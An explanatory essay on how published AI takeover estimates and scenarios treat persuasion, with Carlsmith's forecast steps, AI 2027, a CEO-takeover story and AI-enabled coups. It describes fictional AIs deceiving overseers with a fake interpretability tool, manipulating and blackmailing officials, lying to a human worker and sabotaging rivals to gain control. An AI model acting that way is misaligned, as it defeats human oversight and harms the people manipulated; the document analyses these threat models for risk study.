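# How published estimates of AI takeover risk treat persuasion

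## What a takeover estimate is and where persuasion enters it

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of the people they displace. No such event has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one could. Those who take the possibility seriously have published probabilities for it, written scenarios of how it might happen, and examined particular AI systems for signs that they could bring it about. They also disagree about how much skill at persuasion would help an AI system take over. Some think it could be enough by itself, while others count it as one of several things that would help, or leave it out.

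### Takeover and misalignment

Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. It sets aside cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else, and cases where AI spreads through so many parts of life that people can no longer understand the world well enough to steer it. The paper distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Humans suffer domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they lose the ability to feed and house themselves or build good lives, and disenfranchisement when AI systems take over the decisions that shape civilisation. Most writing on takeover concerns disenfranchisement, which people could suffer while living comfortably.

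Persuasion makes takeover harder to define. Changing what people want is a way to exercise power over them, and an AI system that did it well might steer civilisation while humans still made all the formal decisions. Bales does not count that as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. A forecaster who does count it will include some futures in which AI gained power mainly through persuasion, while another forecaster will leave them out.

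Governments and companies more often write about "loss of control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) write that the phrase usually refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI, and that people who use it often leave "control" undefined. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so humans can lose it without any AI system gaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, the only one that is a takeover, AI systems undermine human oversight. In the passive kind, people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control lapses.

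The usual account begins with a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Or a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

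The step from an unintended goal to a takeover rests on the idea that some things help with almost any goal. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sets out the argument that a capable system with long-term goals has reason to gather money and computing power, and to stop humans from switching it off or rewriting its goals. Bales lays out a similar argument but calls even its detailed versions far from decisive, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

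### Forecasts, scenarios and risk reports

A forecast attaches a probability to an event, usually by some date. 80,000 Hours collects several for AI risk. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report on power-seeking AI shaped much of the later debate, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at 5%, and later at more than 10%. Reviewers of his report gave figures from 0.00002% to above 77%. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, began with a median of 0.3% and reached 1% after working as a team and debating the details. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3% on average, compared with 0.38% among superforecasters.

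These numbers are probabilities of different outcomes, so they can't be compared directly. Extinction is narrower than takeover, since people could survive a takeover, while an "extremely bad" outcome is broader, since humans could cause one by misusing AI. Readers need the reasoning behind a percentage to tell how much of it depends on persuasion.

A scenario describes one way a takeover could happen. In a short one from 80,000 Hours, companies run hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level system as workers. The copies share a concealed goal. They earn money, do research and spread through the economy until shutting them down would wreck it. Meanwhile, they may secure computing infrastructure, hide backups, or develop weapons and hack critical systems. Persuasion appears at one point, when the systems recruit human allies "through persuasion or deception". The author of a scenario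 claims that events could go this way, and each added detail makes it less likely that they will go exactly this way. A scenario without persuasion is therefore weak evidence that its author thinks persuasion is unimportant, because the author may just have picked another path.

In a risk report, a company or institute judges particular AI systems as they stand. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, begins the treatment of misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) with a threat model, then makes numbered claims, including that the models covered are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment running undetected through all their behaviour is very unlikely. Outsiders sometimes check such judgements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic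 risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for that review. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

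A risk report that rates takeover risk "low" and a forecast that puts it at 10% can both be right, because they cover different models. The report covers existing models with their current abilities and safeguards, while the forecast also has to account for models that may be built over the coming decades.

### Narrow and broad persuasion

In early 2023 an AI system hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The system replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. People disagree about whether this was persuasion.

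Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, uses "persuasion" narrowly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. There, the word means changing people's attitudes, beliefs or actions through conversation, by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject. Simon classes deception as manipulation, not persuasion. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, use "persuasion" in nearly the opposite sense, for communication that misleads or manipulates.

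In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) uses "persuasion" broadly to mean a loose family of abilities for getting people to do what one wants. These include deception, building relationships, swaying whole populations, inventing ideologies, and making certain topics unpleasant to think about. They also include controlling what information people see, even when no argument takes place.

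Other researchers categorise persuasion and deception differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing belief or behaviour, manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation, so the Taskrabbit lie counts as all three. Bengio and colleagues list deception and persuasion as separate items among seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute splits influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, so the same lie again falls outside persuasion.

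Writers who define persuasion differently can appear to disagree about risk when they don't. Suppose two writers both believe that skill at honest argument would raise the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point, and that skill at lying, forming attachments and controlling information would raise it by another 6. If one counts only honest argument as persuasion and the other counts all of these skills, the first will report that persuasion adds 1 point and the second that it adds 7.

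Judgements of current ability can also sound opposed because they cover different things. Simon reports an experiment in which chatbots beat experienced campaigners at getting people to give money, while Linch places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Simon's example is a conversation in an experiment, whereas Linch is rating the whole family of abilities as they work in the world. Linch accepts the experimental results, and Simon doubts that they will carry over easily to real influence.

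### Effect size and marginal contribution

Researchers usually express persuasive power as an effect size, which measures how far a message or conversation moves people compared with a control group, most often in points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Simon describes what is probably the largest public study of this kind, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. On average, their attitudes ended up around 10 points away from the control group's. That average could come from everyone moving 10 points, or from one person in five moving 50 while the rest didn't move. Effects in percentage points can also measure different things. Bengio and colleagues tabulate such effects from many experiments, and the largest, 40 points, is a rise in participants' error rate in a sabotage study, which is hardly comparable to a 9-point change in agreement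 about a policy.

The marginal contribution of persuasion is the probability of takeover with a given persuasive ability minus the probability without it, with other abilities held fixed. It differs from an effect size, which describes people in a study.

*marginal contribution = P(takeover with persuasion) − P(takeover without persuasion)*

An AI system can be good at persuasion even when persuasion adds little to its chance of taking over. In an invented example, a misaligned system attempts a takeover by two routes. Talking enough people into helping works with probability 0.6. Using hard power, meaning control through weapons, robots, computer intrusion or physical infrastructure, works with probability 0.9. If the two chances are independent, the attempt fails only when both routes fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96. Without persuasion the probability is 0.9,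 so persuasion adds 6 percentage points.

If the hard-power route instead works with probability 0.1, the attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 with persuasion and 0.1 without it, a difference of 54 percentage points, although persuasive ability has not changed. In general, if persuasion works with probability *a* and the other route with probability *b*, persuasion adds *a*(1 − *b*) to the probability of success, which approaches zero as *b* approaches 1.

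Someone can therefore rate AI as very persuasive and still give persuasion a small part in takeover. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports success rates of about 82% to 99% for six models tested on reversing attitudes. That result is evidence about *a* but not about *b*.

The assumption of independence probably also inflates persuasion's marginal contribution. Careless developers and weak monitoring would help an AI system both win people over and break into computers. If persuasion worked only where hard power would have worked anyway, its marginal contribution would be zero.

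The arithmetic changes when persuasion is a step toward hard power instead of an alternative to it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the worry that an AI system could convince humans to act for it before it can act in the world on its own. If the system in the example must first persuade someone to give it access, it needs both abilities and succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. It cannot start without persuasion, so persuasion adds 54 percentage points, compared with 6 when it was an alternative. In this case, persuasion adds more as hard power gets stronger.

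Timing matters for the same reason. Tadepalli quotes a 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. If abilities arrive in that order, superpersuasion (persuasive ability well beyond that of the best human persuaders) will exist for a period while the other routes to takeover are still mostly unavailable. A forecast that ends in that period should give persuasion more weight than a forecast for 2070.

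All these figures are conditional on an attempt taking place. If the chance of an attempt is one in ten, 54 points become 5.4 and 6 become 0.6. Writers can also use "without persuasion" to mean either an AI system that cannot influence anybody or one that is only as convincing as an ordinary person. The second comparison gives a smaller difference.

An ability can be dangerous even if removing it alone would lower the chance of takeover only slightly. If an attempt has two independent routes that each work 90% of the time, it succeeds 99% of the time. Removing either route lowers that to 90%, and removing both lowers it to zero.

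### Where the estimates part

Getting from a measured effect to a marginal contribution takes assumptions, and the published estimates part on five questions.

1. How many people must help a takeover, knowingly or unknowingly, at each of its stages (the required allies)?
2. Could an AI system get the same help by paying, hiring, deceiving or threatening people, or use machines and need no help at all?
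3. Would other people or other AI systems be arguing the opposite to the same audience, so that the influence is contested?
4. Do small effects grow in proportion to the number of people reached, or is there a tipping point, a share of adopters beyond which a belief or behaviour spreads without further pushing?
5. Does the AI system aim at the general public, or at the few people who hold decisive authority (elite targeting)?

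## The view that persuasion could decide a takeover

Some writers think an AI system could take over mainly by getting people to do things for it. In the purest version, humans do all the physical work. The AI system makes the plans, and the people it has won over fight, build the weapons and manage the money. To an outsider, it would look like one group of people conquering the others. In a more common version, the AI system uses persuasion to get permission, resources and time until it has its own robots and weapons and no longer needs anyone's agreement. Persuasion decides the outcome in both versions, because the attempt would fail early without it.

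### Early versions of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an influential early form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI system trying to gain control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter containing the list, they include intelligence amplification (the system improves its own intelligence), strategizing (it reaches distant goals despite opposition) and social manipulation, which would help it escape human control. A system wouldn't need to start with all of these, because one very good at AI research could use that skill to build social skills for itself. If Bostrom is right about this, a system's poor persuasion in one month is weak evidence about how well it will persuade a year later.

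*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers a different possibility, described in its subtitle as "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.) People would use these tools on each other and on themselves. Kokotajlo worried that the tools would make ideologies stronger and harder to leave, and would favour whichever ideologies controlled the technology platforms. But he expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve alongside them, so that people's collective ability to work out what is true would get worse, though not massively. He later called the subtitle a mistake.

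Bostrom lists persuasion as one power among several, and Kokotajlo, in his post, expected it to have a modest effect, so neither treats it as decisive. But five years after that post, Kokotajlo led a team that wrote a scenario in which an AI system itself persuades people, for its own ends, and gains much more from it.

### A takeover by lobbying

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published AI 2027, a story about the near future with two endings. They worked on it for over a year, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a misaligned system, Agent-4. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs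 a successor, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

In November 2027 Agent-5 sets out to win more freedom from the committee. It makes sure the members see no evidence that would make them stop, and it produces evidence to reassure them, including a fake tool for reading an AI system's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The delighted committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy in areas including lobbying, defence research and cyberattacks on China.

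By December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can video-call Agent-5, which appears as a charismatic avatar. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. Agent-5 slants its advice to serve its own aims and trades favours between politicians. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

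In the scenario, the AI convinces the US military in 2028 that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises better ones within months. Commanders put aside their discomfort about letting weapons operate without human approval. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply, and by the end of the year these zones are producing a million robots a month.

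The AI systems then propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both countries to flourish, but its real purpose is to serve the two misaligned systems that designed it. In 2030 Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand its factories into areas where people live. A few months later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

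The killing at the end relies on hard power, but Agent-5 has little of that in December 2027. It could plausibly launch a coup then, but it holds back because humans could probably still switch it off. Over the next two years, officials leave it running, put it in charge of factories and weapons, and give it land. Persuasion is therefore a step toward hard power in this scenario, and taking persuasion away could remove most of Agent-5's chance of success.

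It's less clear how good at persuasion Agent-5 has to be. The scenario rates its politics ability at 4.0 in December 2027, meaning "wildly superhuman". But the team writes in an appendix that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. They deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligent system could convince anyone of anything. Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics very well, and the committee already wants to agree with it. The committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind.

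Two of the writers have since played down the role of exceptional persuasion. Lifland retold the race ending on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) and said that the AI systems spread through the company and the government because they are so capable, and maybe also because they are "doing a bit of persuasion". He put more weight on competition, since a country that keeps its AI systems out of power expects to lose to one that doesn't. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team argued about whether to include superpersuasion. He thinks persuasion would speed things up, because AI systems can use it before they have automated anything, but that the scenario wouldn't change much if superpersuasion were impossible.

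The scenario therefore supports a narrower claim than its score for politics suggests, though in one way a more worrying one. If a typical lobbyist's skill is enough, it is no comfort that superpersuasion may be far away. But much of Agent-5's success in the story comes from things other than skill at persuasion. Officials fear China and find Agent-5 enormously useful, and they might have given it a good deal of control even if it had never argued for it. The fake tool matters too, because honest evidence about Agent-5's thoughts could have changed the committee's mind. Linch would count the fake tool as persuasion, but Simon would not.

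Agent-5 also faces little effective opposition. The humans who argue against it look like conspiracy theorists, and China's AI, the only rival that understands what is happening, makes a deal with it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written later by the same team at the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind.

### Could AI out-persuade the best humans?

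Alexander thinks superpersuasion is possible, though he says the team is only "weakly predicting" it. He argues that charm is an ordinary skill, which some people learn faster than others, and that a superintelligent system could learn it too. At the very least, it could combine the talents of the best human charmers, strategists and gurus.

He then argues that the best humans are probably nowhere near the limit of charisma. If the laws of physics stopped anything from moving faster than 15 miles an hour, many good runners would reach that speed and bunch together there. Instead, Usain Bolt is far ahead of the rest, which suggests that the top human speed depends on how many humans there are and not on any natural limit. The most charismatic people stand out in the same way, and it would be a strange coincidence if the most charismatic human happened to be exactly at the limit.

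The argument gives fairly good reason to think that AI could become more persuasive than the best humans, but it can't show by how much. AI may also take longer to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics. Persuading others has long helped humans survive and reproduce, so evolution has probably made us unusually good at it, whereas there was little selection for proving theorems. Persuasion is also harder to train, because a computer can check a proof at once, but it may take months to find out whether a politician has really changed her mind.

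Running has a long evolutionary history, as persuasion does, and cars are still much faster than Usain Bolt. But persuasion, unlike a car's speed, depends on another person's cooperation. A listener can stop listening, or decide in advance not to change her mind, and then a better argument may not help.

The AI Box experiment, a game associated with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, tests how well people resist persuasion. One player plays an AI shut inside a computer and tries to talk the other into letting it out. The second player can win just by refusing, yet some have lost, including in games that Yudkowsky had no part in. This is some evidence that people overrate their own resistance, but it's weak evidence about takeover, because letting out an imaginary AI has no real consequences and the players chose to take part.

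*AI 2027* doesn't rely on the strong claim. In its scenario, Agent-5 runs as 400,000 linked copies that can talk to every important official at once and share everything they learn, which no human politician could do, however charming.

### A company head who takes power through politics

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario Kastner (2025) wrote for the AI Futures Project, gives political persuasion a larger role. It isn't an AI takeover in the usual sense, because a human ends up in charge, but the same political methods would work for an AI. Kastner points out that from the outside, the scenario would look basically identical to one in which the AI system was only pretending to be loyal and later turned on its master.

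The story assumes that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, but that checking what goals a system has is harder, so nobody notices the plot. It also assumes that one company is well ahead of its rivals, and that its chief executive wants power and takes the chance when he sees it. Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since it's hard to be sure you have given a system the right goals if you can't check them.

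In one scenario, the chief executive of OpenBrain fears in July 2027 that the government will push him aside, so he talks the problem over with a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The next month he tells a few submissive employees that he is running a secret investigation into insider threats, and they give him the access he needs. His copies of Agent-3 then train the company's next system to be secretly loyal to him.

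From here on, the AI systems manipulate other people. When members of the government's new oversight committee consider grabbing more power, Agent-4 scares them off by exaggerating the risks. Agent-5 and the committee then lobby the government to combine all American computing power for AI into one project, so rival companies can no longer compete. The heads of those companies ask to inspect Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. It passes their tests by deceiving them, and officials attribute the executives' remaining doubts to envy.

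Next, Agent-5 turns the chief executive into a public figure. It writes his speeches and tells him what to post online. It helps him more than it helps everyone else, and it quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. Because it runs or writes the software that ranks posts on most social media sites, it can promote good stories about him and bury bad ones. An ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, until foreign governments negotiate with him first and meet the president afterwards for the ceremony.

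By this point he could seize power by force, since Agent-5 has planted hidden weaknesses in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons. An appendix to AI 2027 describes a military coup as the easiest kind of power grab to imagine. Once robot armies are stronger than human ones, whoever controls the AI wins, regardless of what human soldiers are willing to fight for.

An earlier draft of Kastner's scenario ended in a military coup. He dropped it because he thought a coup would cause a lot of unnecessary turmoil and resistance, even with a superintelligent system running it, and because a system that could control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably also do something less heavy-handed.

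The second reason weakens the case that persuasion was decisive, because if force would have worked too, persuasion mostly made the takeover quieter. Kastner also says the chief executive is already in an essentially winning position in August 2027, when he has secretly loyal AI but no public following. He got there with technical work and a lie to a few employees. One argument for persuasion is that Agent-5 would have had no weapons to sabotage if officials hadn't trusted it to help design them.

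AI Futures Project members put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takeover happens. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely would halve those figures, to between 1% and 10%, to get the overall probability. The range covers every way a chief executive might become dictator, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that AI persuasion puts someone in power. Kastner thinks his story is one of a few that are about equally likely. If there were four such stories and no others, his would have a probability of between 0.5% and 5%, again assuming no AI takeover.

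A reader who commented on the scenario thought the methods were too gentle for the result. Plenty of people already push hard for power, so slightly biased social media and a little sabotage might not change much. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that such methods could multiply the odds of success by at most 10. That would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 100, but a chance of 10% to about 53%. If the guess is right, subtle persuasion makes a big difference only to outcomes that were already fairly likely. The same reader thought the decision to keep racing in the team's earlier scenario was one of these, with a better than 10% chance of happening without any manipulation.

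Kastner replied that each person could get the messages most likely to move them, and that the chief executive could take credit for everything good that Agent-5 did. He also thought that political skill equal to the best humans' could be enough if the AI system knew what everyone wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. After learning that Agent-5 was meant to be wildly superhuman at politics, the reader conceded that such manipulation had a more than 50% chance of working. So most of the disagreement was about how skilled the system would be.

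Another reader objected that there is quite a lot of research on nudging large groups of people, but that getting a particular person to do a particular thing is different, and a political takeover requires both. Kastner's reply doesn't solve this problem.

### What human dictators show

Napoleon, Lenin, Hitler and Stalin offer some evidence for this view. They gained control of large countries with ordinary human abilities, in good part by winning people over. An AI system only slightly better than the best human persuaders might be able to do the same by picking a human to back and helping that person to power. It wouldn't need superpersuasion in the sense of being able to talk anyone into anything.

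Dictators never control everything, since they depend on generals, officials and an economy that they can't simply order about. This is one objection to the view, but dictators have still had enough power for an AI system's purposes. Under Stalin, for example, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. To get factories, laboratories and robots, an AI system would need a government that could order people to build them, and it could watch officials far more closely than any secret police has.

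The more serious worry is that dictators were lucky. Perhaps a country in crisis was going to get a dictator anyway, and these men happened to be in the right place. The reply is that they wanted power unusually badly, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI system could wait as well. It could also help cause a crisis, or use one that AI itself might cause by putting large numbers of people out of work.

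This is a good argument that ambition and skill matter, but it leaves out the people who had both and never gained power. Almost all successful dictators may have been ambitious schemers even if only one ambitious schemer in ten thousand ever becomes a dictator. To know how much skill helps, we'd need to compare the failures with the successes.

Unlike a human politician, an AI system can make up for low odds by backing many people at once and putting more effort into whoever does well. As an invented example, if it backs 100 people who each have an independent 1% chance of taking power, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a stable economy would hold back all 100 and the police might find the others after catching one. If they all succeeded or failed together, the probability would be only 1%, the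 same as for backing one person.

An AI system would also have to find these people. Religions show that humans can recruit large numbers of followers, but also that doing so is difficult. Adults usually have beliefs already, and most religions have grown more through births, conquest or the conversion of rulers than by winning people over one at a time. An AI system would have the advantage of being able to answer its followers. Some people have already wrecked their lives after long conversations with chatbots, acting in ways that surprised those who knew them. But these people may be unusually vulnerable, and someone whose life is falling apart may not be much use to a conspiracy. A small group of capable people who trust each other because they trust the same AI system would probably be more dangerous than a crowd of devotees.

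Perhaps the best objection is that power is something like an efficient market. Many clever people are always looking for ways to gain political power, so any easy way is probably already in use or blocked, just as bargains are hard to find in a financial market because so many people are looking for them. And while a computer with a security flaw stays open to the same attack until someone fixes it, people who notice they are being manipulated become suspicious, warn others and change the rules.

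Competition for political power has not always prevented takeovers. Revolutions are common, and skilled politicians have repeatedly taken over countries in bad times and ruled them until they died. These cases don't show that anyone can win such contests reliably. Some investors beat the stock market in any given year, but it's still hard to know in advance which ones will. An AI system would have a real advantage if it could influence many more people than any human politician and learn from all of them, but the advantage would be smaller if its rivals had similar systems advising them.

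An AI system that gained power but couldn't build robots or run power stations without people would still depend on the people it ruled, and they might change their minds. Its best move would probably be to convince everyone that AI was safe and get them to build robots quickly, much as Agent-5 does. Persuasion could get the robots built, but the system would still depend on people unless the robots worked.

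## The view that persuasion speeds up a takeover that rests on other abilities

Other writers think a takeover would depend mainly on research, engineering, hacking and strategy. In their view, persuasion might get an AI system what it needs sooner, but a system that was bad at it could still succeed.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith treats persuasion roughly this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The systems he worries about make plans, understand what power would do for them, and have what he calls advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, strategy in business, war or politics, and persuasion or manipulation.

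The definition requires skill at only some set of tasks, so a system that is excellent at hacking and engineering could meet it even if it is bad at persuasion. A system that is excellent only at persuasion might meet it too, but Carlsmith deliberately made the definition easy to meet and acknowledges that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith goes through eleven factors that could help or limit a system trying to gain power. Persuasion comes up mainly in two of them. A system that needed human labour could get it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. It could also use social influence more broadly, for example by manipulating political debate, lobbying against monitoring, spreading mistrust or backing particular politicians. Most of the other factors, such as computing power, money, hacking, new technology and weapons, depend less on changing anyone's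 mind. Carlsmith also expects automated factories and vehicles to be easier for an AI system to control than ones that need human workers, and there may be many more of them by the time such systems exist. If so, persuading workers would matter less.

He estimates the chance that each of six steps will happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones have, and multiplies the chances together to get his probability.

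| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
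| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is the closest to a probability of takeover. Carlsmith stresses that his figures are rough, and his total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for the same steps. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't say there which steps had become more likely.

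None of the six figures is specifically for persuasion, but persuasion could affect several of them. If removing persuasion lowered the fifth step by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%, so persuasion would account for about a quarter of the risk. A misaligned system might also use persuasion to get people to deploy it, and to hide what it was doing afterwards. If removing persuasion lowered the third, fourth and fifth steps by a quarter each, the total would fall to 2.2%, and persuasion would account for more than half of the risk. These reductions are invented, but they show how an ability that helps a little at several steps can matter a lot overall.

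Carlsmith warns that people who multiply probabilities like this may underestimate how connected the steps are. Persuasion could be one connection. If a system had already used persuasion to get past its developers, that would be evidence that it could also persuade people who tried to stop it later.

The forecasts by superforecasters and AI researchers are also totals, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from persuasion. A reader of Kastner's scenario did guess at a figure for persuasion, a tenfold limit, but it applies only to that scenario.

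### Persuasion in a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people using AI to seize power over a country. As in Kastner's scenario, such a coup would become an AI takeover only if the AI turned against the people it seemed to serve.

The authors describe three ways that advanced AI could make coups easier:

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and robots might not.
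- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, as in Kastner's story, and they could pass the loyalty on to the systems they design, including ones that control weapons.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to outplan or outfight everyone else.

The paper discusses persuasion mainly under exclusive access. Its abstract lists the relevant superhuman abilities as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. A later summary of the same mechanism leaves out persuasion but keeps the other three. This may only be for brevity, but persuasion also has a limited part in the paper's scenarios.

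"AI-Enabled Coups" describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Someone could openly order the coup because the robots answer to them alone, exploit a loyalty secretly built into the robots, hack the robots, or secretly build a new force. Persuasion isn't the main tool in any of these. It matters more in the report's example of an executive coup, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits on his own power. His AI systems are superhuman at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis, and their targeted messages win his party landslide victories. But persuasion is still one of several tools, because he also has the systems spy on the public, take opponents to court and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign country.

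In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he thinks loyal military robots could be enough for a coup by themselves. A president could insist that the robots follow the commander-in-chief, push the policy through during a crisis with China, and then ignore anyone who tried to limit his power. He wouldn't need brilliant AI advice, because the strategy would be obvious.

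Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal robots. He thinks the most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on how to put loyal AI into the army and the government. He also mentions that a superintelligent system could quickly design powerful new weapons and build them in automated factories, though he calls this more like science fiction. In both cases the plotters end up relying on hard power, and persuasion at most helps them get it.

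Hard power still depends partly on what people believe, at least while armies consist of people. Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's theory, from the book *Seizing Power*, that soldiers facing a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement can come true. In one of the Forethought scenarios, officers hack an AI system that most of the military uses for advice and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support. This takes hacking, but it works by changing people's minds, so attributing its success entirely to hacking would understate the importance of persuasion.

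Exclusive access would also make persuasion more useful to a plotter. Clark (2026), in issue 462 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, quotes researchers who found that AI could raise more money for charity than human canvassers. They think such AI could concentrate influence among people who are already powerful, but that if it were cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with them.

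### How good is persuasion compared with everything else?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2020 post about persuasion tools argued that what matters is the ratio of our skill at persuasion to our other skills that shape the future. If better persuasion were worrying in itself, the commenter reasoned, education should worry us more, because it also makes people better at arguing. The commenter concluded that it isn't obvious that AI makes things worse, but granted that AI could change the ratio suddenly and that this is a reason for caution.

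Kokotajlo wasn't convinced by the comparison with education. As far as he could tell, education hadn't recently made people much more rational as a group, and the internet had probably had a larger effect. He thought persuasion deserved special attention partly because the tools for it were already arriving.

They were discussing how societies come to hold their values, which is a different question from whether an AI system could take over. The reply expressed doubt, for example, that anyone could get people to devote themselves to making paperclips, since ordinary human values are so much more attractive. Kokotajlo agreed. But an AI system with that goal wouldn't have to convert anybody to it. It could persuade people that it was safe and useful, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, and make the paperclips later.

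A ratio is still useful for thinking about takeover if it compares an AI system's persuasion with its own skill at research, hacking and building weapons, and with people's ability to check what it tells them. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system's absolute skill at hacking matters less than how it fares against the defences of its time. If AI makes people better at spotting manipulation as quickly as it makes manipulation better, persuasion might not become any more dangerous.

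Suppose instead that defences stay the same while an AI system improves at everything together. For simplicity, let *p* be both its chance of getting what it needs through persuasion and its chance of getting it through hard power. If the two are independent, persuasion adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the system's chance of success when either route is enough, and *p* × *p* when it needs both.

| Chance that each ability works (*p*) | Persuasion adds, if either is enough | Persuasion adds, if both are needed |
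|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 81 points |
| 99% | 1 point | 98 points |

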